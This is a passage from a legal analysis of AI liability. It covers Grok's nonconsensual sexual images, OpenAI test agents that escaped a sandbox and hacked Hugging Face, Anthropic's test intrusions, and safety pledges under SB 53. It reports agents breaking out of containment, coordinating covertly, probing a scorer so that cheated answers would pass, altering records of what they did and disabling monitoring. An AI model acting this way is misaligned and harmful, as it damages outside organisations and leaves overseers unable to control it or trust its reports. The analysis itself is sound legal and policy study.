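Legally, however, the group consists of separate companies, and even specialists described their roles differently. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* named xAI as Grok's creator and X as the platform that embedded it. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) said the provider of X developed Grok. The distinction mattered in Britain, where Ofcom had power over X's conduct but very little over xAI's.

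### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides the social network. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), such a company must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. These duties cover illegal images that users share with each other, whatever tool produced them, so Ofcom doesn't have to decide whether Grok or the user made a picture.

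The Act covers much less of what happens in a private chat. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act generally covers images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet only if users can share them with other users of the service or the images are pornographic. For pornography, the main duty is to prevent children from accessing it. The same picture of a woman could therefore be covered when Grok posted it on X but not when a user generated it on Grok's website.

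Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not face this limit because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. It opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering both Grok's development and deployment.

Ofcom tested Grok on X with its own accounts in February and March, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints about it. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography, and X had fixed the problem. At that point Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the formal step before a finding against a company, and no decision had been reported by early December. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

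The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent it a report before introducing them. This places responsibility on the decision to deploy. If X was required to assess the risks and did not, it broke the law when it introduced the features, before any user misused them.

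Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, but on 3 December Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome. By then a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools had taken effect.

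Platform law applies to developers indirectly. It applied to this group because it owned a social network and let Grok publish there. Most of that law would not have applied to a developer that sold the same image generator only as a private app.

### California's attorney general

The United States has no general equivalent of these platform laws. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement took effect only in May 2026, months after the flood of Grok images.

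California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January and, two days later, sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. In his letter, he treated xAI as a participant, whereas X had mentioned only users in its early statement. There were no reports by early December that Bonta had sued xAI or closed the investigation.

### The private suits and the terms of service

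St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January and called the damage "completely foreseeable". xAI almost immediately sued her in Texas for breaching its terms of service. Since November 2024, X's terms have required federal lawsuits to be filed in the Northern District of Texas. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) pointed out that those courts are far from the company's headquarters in Bastrop.

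St. Clair says the terms don't apply because her case is about images that other people had Grok make, not about her own use of X. This is reasonable, since a stranger with no account could bring the same claim and xAI would have no contract to use against her. The argument has not worked so far, and a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July. In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. By December, there were no reports that either court had decided whether xAI was liable for the images.

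xAI did worse in a proposed class action in San José, California. It argued that three of the four plaintiffs had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about the new terms and had kept using X. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to future revisions. In late September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* carried the ruling).

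Another San José judge had already refused to enforce Grok's terms in a privacy case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, because the sign-up page and chat screen did not make them conspicuous enough, as PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reported. But xAI says three judges in the same district have enforced X's Texas clause. The results may depend on details as small as the design of a button. So far, the litigation has mostly been about where it should be heard.

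The fourth San José plaintiff is not alleged to use X. She says that her father took pictures showing her when she was under 18 and had Grok edit them so that the two of them appeared to have just had sex. Police arrested him on charges related to child sexual abuse material. The images never appeared on X, so a regulator with power only over the social network could not have acted on them. If the allegation is true, the father is plainly to blame, but that would not settle whether a careful developer would have built a model that refused him.

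### Whether the user or the company makes the image

One of Musk's supporters compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what somebody writes. The user chose the woman, found her photograph and asked for a sexualised image without her consent. In most cases nobody at xAI would have known about the request. The xAI group's terms also place responsibility on the user by treating Grok's output as the user's content, but they don't bind the woman in the image.

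But a person using a pen has to do the drawing, whereas a Grok user can type three words, perhaps add a photograph, and have xAI's model generate the naked body. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over an image to count as its author. Although copyright concerns ownership rather than liability for harm, and the Office did not treat the AI system as the author either, its reasoning counts against the idea that asking for a picture is the same as making it.

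A commissioned painter is a closer comparison. If a client gives a painter a photograph of a woman who is a stranger and the painter paints her nude as ordered, both have wronged her. Grok isn't a person and can't take the painter's share of the blame, so that share belongs to xAI, which runs it. xAI could object that a painter sees the picture, while its staff did not look at each image. That objection would help xAI more against a criminal charge than against a negligence claim, because the company had promoted a "spicy" mode for its image generator in 2025 and could have foreseen such requests.

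Users are to blame for the pictures they asked for, but the company is responsible for opening image generation to everyone on X and having Grok's account publish the results. Without those decisions, there would have been far fewer pictures. Section 230 is as weak a defence for Grok's pictures as it is for ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine. The pen comparison works better for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, because the developer never receives the request and can't refuse it.

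Legislators can hold both the user and the company responsible without deciding who created the image. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so the law covers users whether they count as creating the image or only requesting it. Minnesota targeted the companies by banning services that let users make such images. The ban took effect on 1 August, with fines of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

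xAI sued to block the Minnesota law, with support from the US Justice Department. Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction, and Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quoted his order. Frank described the law as a choice to "prohibit the provision of AI tools to users who create such images". He thus called Grok a tool and its users the creators, as xAI might have wished, and still let the state enforce the law against the company.

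Some people who dislike both Musk and nudification apps also criticise the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that Minnesota drafted it too broadly. This concern is serious because a company facing $500,000 fines may block lawful art and swimwear photographs as well as abuse. Frank's ruling was preliminary, so xAI can still try to have the law struck down.

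## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

xAI could blame Grok's users for the images they had asked for. OpenAI had nobody comparable to blame in July 2026, when models it was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models, set their task and run them on its own systems, so it was developer, deployer and user at once.

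### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It gave them problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It ran many copies of the models as agents and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to keep them off the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

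Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the warning in May, and *AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), is the source for the date of the escape.

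| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping the sandbox and lets the evaluation run |
| 9 July | Models reach the open internet |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
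| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face counted roughly 17,000 actions against its systems, and the agents reached five customer datasets, among other material.

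Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to get the test answers. But METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers by cheating and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make the answers look legitimate. Some agents also altered records of what they had done. OpenAI found that its models behaved worst when it gave them a lot of computing time and a problem that might be impossible.

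Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a good score on a test that OpenAI set. That makes it hard to argue that the break-in had nothing to do with OpenAI's business, even though nobody at the company asked for it.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and investigated it largely with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company first tried a model from a leading American lab, but guardrails meant to stop attackers kept blocking the work, so it switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face then published, with contributions from OpenAI, a 23-page account of the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was "grateful for the collaboration with OpenAI". As of early December, there were no reports that Hugging Face had sued.

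### Rogue AI or careless testing

Much of the press coverage was about AI going rogue. Writing in Lawfare, Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, criticised the hype and noted that, by OpenAI's account, the models were trying to cheat on a task, not to attack anyone. The legal news site Above the Law complained that the idea of an existential threat had "sucked up all the media attention" and left little for the question of whether anyone had broken the law.

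Their complaint is fair as far as responsibility goes. "Rogue" makes the software sound like the wrongdoer and OpenAI like a bystander, but people at OpenAI decided how strong to make the sandbox, which safeguards to remove and whether to carry on after May. Still, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that no human had ordered, and it is reasonable to find that alarming.

OpenAI says the behaviour was unintended and the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It accepted that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt would help to show how clearly OpenAI had told them to stay inside the sandbox, which bears on whether the company was careless.

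Bonta, the California attorney general who had investigated xAI over Grok, was much harsher. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the non-profit and the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed their protections, tested them in a flawed environment, and told the public it was watching them constantly. He says it then "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

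Bonta also alleges in the complaint that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered informational websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases holding health information. He alleges that they also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

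The incidents behind the figure of 80 may have varied greatly in seriousness. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the Hugging Face break-in is the most severe activity of this kind it has found. Bonta says he can't assess the others because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. He had to rely on subpoenas partly because California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report a break-in that killed or injured nobody. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

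OpenAI replied in a statement that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major labs had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

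This reply may help OpenAI more with the public than in court. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The independent report also falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense. METR and Redwood could examine about 1,300 agent transcripts and question staff, but OpenAI had limited them to one week of events and, unlike a judge, they had no power to impose consequences.

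### Hacking law and the missing intention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year, and Hugging Face's costs could easily have reached that amount.

The word "intentionally" makes criminal liability hard to establish. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another company's systems would be committing a crime. The question is harder when an autonomous agent does it. The agents have no legal capacity to commit a crime, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

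Cohen and colleagues think OpenAI could be liable anyway. They rely on a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and in doing so "recklessly causes damage". In their view, it could be reckless to run a very capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world.

But the recklessness in this clause relates only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so carelessly letting an agent break in wouldn't be enough. The Act also defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, which copying a file doesn't necessarily cause. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI would probably cite another provision, which bars civil claims under the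 Act for negligent software design.

Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris worm case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to keep the program from slowing the machines down, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

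The Morris case shows that a person can be liable even when a program goes further than its creator planned, but the intrusion must still be intentional. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its models out of them.

The comparison would be much closer if somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were entering outside systems and let them continue. The escapes in late May are therefore important, but a model can leave a sandbox without entering anyone else's computer, and it isn't publicly known how much the staff who saw those escapes understood. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" could describe an employee who missed the signs and was at most careless, or one who understood them and did nothing, which is closer to knowing about the intrusion. Even knowledge may not be enough, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally"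 in the rule on access to make the offence harder to prove.

Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have been more reluctant to establish a company's intent this way.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order can change which cases prosecutors choose but not what they must prove. As of early December, there were no reports of charges against OpenAI or its staff.

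British law has a similar problem. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to apply if OpenAI's fault was designing or containing the system negligently or recklessly. The firm sees a potential gap in the legislation and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offence.

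*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI would have been automatically liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. Courts make an exception when an employee is acting for purely personal reasons, but cheating on the employer's own test would hardly qualify. A model is not legally an employee, so a company currently takes on less automatic liability when it gives a task to agents than when it gives the task to employees. This oddity matters less if Hugging Face can show that OpenAI was itself careless.

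### Whose access it was

Two weeks after OpenAI's admission, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent visits it. The agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) was an optional assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, that can find and buy things for a user. Perplexity had been told by Amazon to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. When Perplexity did not, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

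On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled that order. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the CFAA refers to access by a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the user was the person who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's.

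Because the case had not gone to trial, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. It left open whether a company could control an agent enough to count as entering a computer itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant did.

Hugging Face's case differs on the facts that mattered most. No customer had sent the agents, and they ran on OpenAI's systems. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the result might be different for an agent that communicates with another company's servers without going through a user's device. If access requires a person and there was no user, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for that person, since the only alternative is that, legally, nobody accessed Hugging Face's computers.

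A different test leads to the same conclusion. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu argues that courts should ask "whose errand" an agent was on instead of where it runs. A shopping assistant is on its user's errand, so it should normally share whatever permission the user has to enter a system. The agents that entered Hugging Face were on OpenAI's errand, and OpenAI had no permission to pass on to them.

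But attributing the access to OpenAI would not show that OpenAI intended it. Wu thinks the intent must be a human's, normally that of the person who gave the agent its task, and the OpenAI researchers had asked for solutions to test problems. The Ninth Circuit also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and OpenAI would ask for the same treatment.

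California's hacking law might suit Hugging Face better. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. "Causes" describes OpenAI's part in the break-in quite well, and knowledge is easier to prove than intent. Hugging Face would still need evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew before 20 July what the agents were doing.

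### Negligence

Hugging Face would have a much better claim in negligence than under hacking law, because negligence doesn't require intent. The question of duty is also simpler than in the Florida State University case, because OpenAI's own test created the danger and no criminal acted between OpenAI and the victim.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI was careless. It was training and testing models to break into computers, so a break-in was an obvious risk. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and the company took a week to learn what had happened.

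OpenAI can argue that it took precautions, that the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about, and that no company had experienced an attack like this before. A court would probably not require it to have predicted the message board or the choice of Hugging Face, because defendants need to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the way it happens. The unknown flaw is a stronger defense because even a careful company can't fix a flaw it has no way of finding, though OpenAI could still have stopped the test in May.

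OpenAI's point about other labs is relevant because courts consider what an industry normally does. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar non-profits told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

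Causation is also easier to establish than in the Raine case, which requires guessing what a distressed person would have done if a conversation had gone differently. OpenAI has the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face has its server records, and OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the break-in.

The difficulty is likely to be the type of loss. Hugging Face probably spent a good deal of money investigating the attack and replacing credentials, but nobody was hurt and no property was physically damaged. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak had driven thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, and the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses that had lost customers sue in negligence for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could reply that the agents entered its own servers, whereas the gas leak only drove away the businesses' customers.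 It would have to persuade a court that unauthorised access to data is closer to property damage than to lost trade.

Hugging Face may also have a contract claim against OpenAI, which was its customer. A party that breaks a contract can be liable even if it was not careless and did not intend the breach. If OpenAI had accepted terms that forbade unauthorised access, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI broke them through its agents. OpenAI might reply that the terms covered only what its staff did with their accounts, or that they capped its liability.

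### Public nuisance and the size of the penalty

Bonta claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is not suing over Hugging Face's losses.

In California, a public nuisance must substantially affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. A break-in at one company doesn't obviously qualify. Bonta argues that the nuisance is the way OpenAI tests its models, which he says endangers "any computer or network connected to the internet" and forces the public to pay to protect itself. The other alleged intrusions are therefore very important to his case.

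*People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017) gives Bonta some support. Paint companies promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous to children. A California appeals court held that they had created a public nuisance and could be ordered to pay for inspecting houses and removing the hazard. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew of a danger and exposed the public to it. But the lead was still on the walls when the case reached court, while OpenAI can say that the July attack is over and it has repaired its safeguards.

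Bonta therefore has to show that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Ramakrishnan's concern about developers who investigate dangers applies here, because OpenAI disclosed a weakness and the state used it in a lawsuit a month later. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to record their reasons each time they reduce a safeguard, since a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Both are right, because whether a record helps or hurts a company depends on whether its decision was sensible.

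The claim under the Unfair Competition Law fits the facts more easily. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight when it did not. As in the eight states' suits over ChatGPT, he needs to show that particular statements were likely to mislead. He doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so with two defendants each violation could cost $5,000. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

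| If the court counts | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action against Hugging Face | 17,000 | $85 million |

These are illustrations, and a court might not use any of them. If Bonta proves deception, the court might count how often OpenAI made or circulated the misleading statements. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after counting materials the company distributed to doctors and patients.

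Bonta has also asked for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. If those orders slow OpenAI's research, they could cost the company more than the penalties. Hugging Face could receive restitution, but none of the money from the penalties.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, limits how a company in OpenAI's position could defend itself in a civil suit. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

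The law excludes defences like Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. But a defendant can still use any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could argue that some of the losses had another cause, or that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to get out. It could also try to shift part of the blame to the maker of the software that the agents used to escape, or to Hugging Face for leaving weaknesses in its own security.

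OpenAI is allowed to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, but not that the model did it by itself. These defences can be close, and a judge will have to decide when a lawyer has crossed from the first into the second. The difference matters because OpenAI has to discuss what it knew if it argues that the model's actions were unforeseeable. It could lose on foreseeability if the jury sees the warnings from May.

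AB 316 doesn't make developers liable for everything their models do. Hugging Face would still have to prove every element of its claim. OpenAI could still dispute intent under the CFAA, because a state can't change what a federal statute requires. It is less clear how AB 316 applies to Bonta's suit, since the plaintiff is the people of California and much of the complaint is about deception and future danger.

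AB 316 has a modest practical effect, mainly sparing plaintiffs an argument over whether an AI's autonomy excuses the defendant. Courts already treat software as a tool that belongs to somebody, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's assistant, and few judges would have accepted autonomy as a complete defence.

### Anthropic's test intrusions

A few days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of its past tests, where it found the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

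This partly supports OpenAI's complaint that it is not the only lab with the problem, but the failures were different. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic's models already had a connection, so they may have treated real companies' computers as part of the exercise. If so, it is even harder to justify calling the models rogue, and whoever set up the tests deserves more scrutiny.

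An intentional intrusion would be very hard to prove against Anthropic if nobody there knew about the internet connection. Negligence might be easier to prove than in OpenAI's case, because checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is much simpler than finding an unknown flaw in a sandbox. Anthropic's promise in Claude's constitution to take full responsibility for its own actions would cover the misconfiguration, but not the three organisations' costs.

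A claim also depends on the victim knowing that something happened. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have had a reason to sue if Anthropic had not gone back through its records.

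## Safety pledges and California's frontier AI law

Anthropic disclosed its test intrusions although no American law clearly required it to. Much of what developers do about severe risks is also voluntary. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law did not require, and a company that breaks one may face only bad publicity. But such a promise can gain legal force later. A legislature can order companies to keep it, a regulator can treat it as a misleading claim, a court can use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, or a state can write it into an agreement.

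### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The original signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, but the commitments included no penalty for failing to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the 20 companies still had none on METR's list.

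Most frameworks follow an "if-then" rule. The company defines a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By METR's count, nine of the 12 companies stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

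The wording of a safety pledge affects whether anyone could show that the developer broke it. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and an outsider could in principle show that it had broken this promise. xAI described procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see how it could break a statement about what it may do.

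The frameworks cover few of the harms that have reached the courts. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains that the frameworks are for severe, large-scale risks such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither Adam Raine's death nor Grok's images would have triggered any of the thresholds it describes.

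The Frontier Model Forum also describes an unsettled question about what to measure risk against. A developer can use a fixed standard, which may leave it behind less careful rivals. Or it can measure how much risk its model adds beyond that of models rivals have already released, but then every company's standards may weaken together, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

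Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it removed that language. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest measures are now in the second group.

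One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests had turned out less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated.

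Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

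Williams and Freund still had serious concerns. They thought a real pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, whereas people will be less alarmed if it reports that the risk is too high and then justifies releasing the model. Anthropic added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of the reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more positive than they began, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the substance, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he too thought it better to break them openly than silently.

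The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the newest international pledge, is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The alerts could be useful, since two of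 the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. But a company that skips outside testing can say that testing was not appropriate, and the Call gives nobody the power to overrule that judgement.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature was the first in the United States to make companies keep such promises. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

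California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

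A large frontier developer must also:

- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months;
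- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

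Suppose Larch, a large frontier developer, says in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before Larch releases it. In 2024, skipping the test would have caused Larch some embarrassment. Now California can seek a penalty without showing that the model hurt anyone. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an official can take Larch to court.

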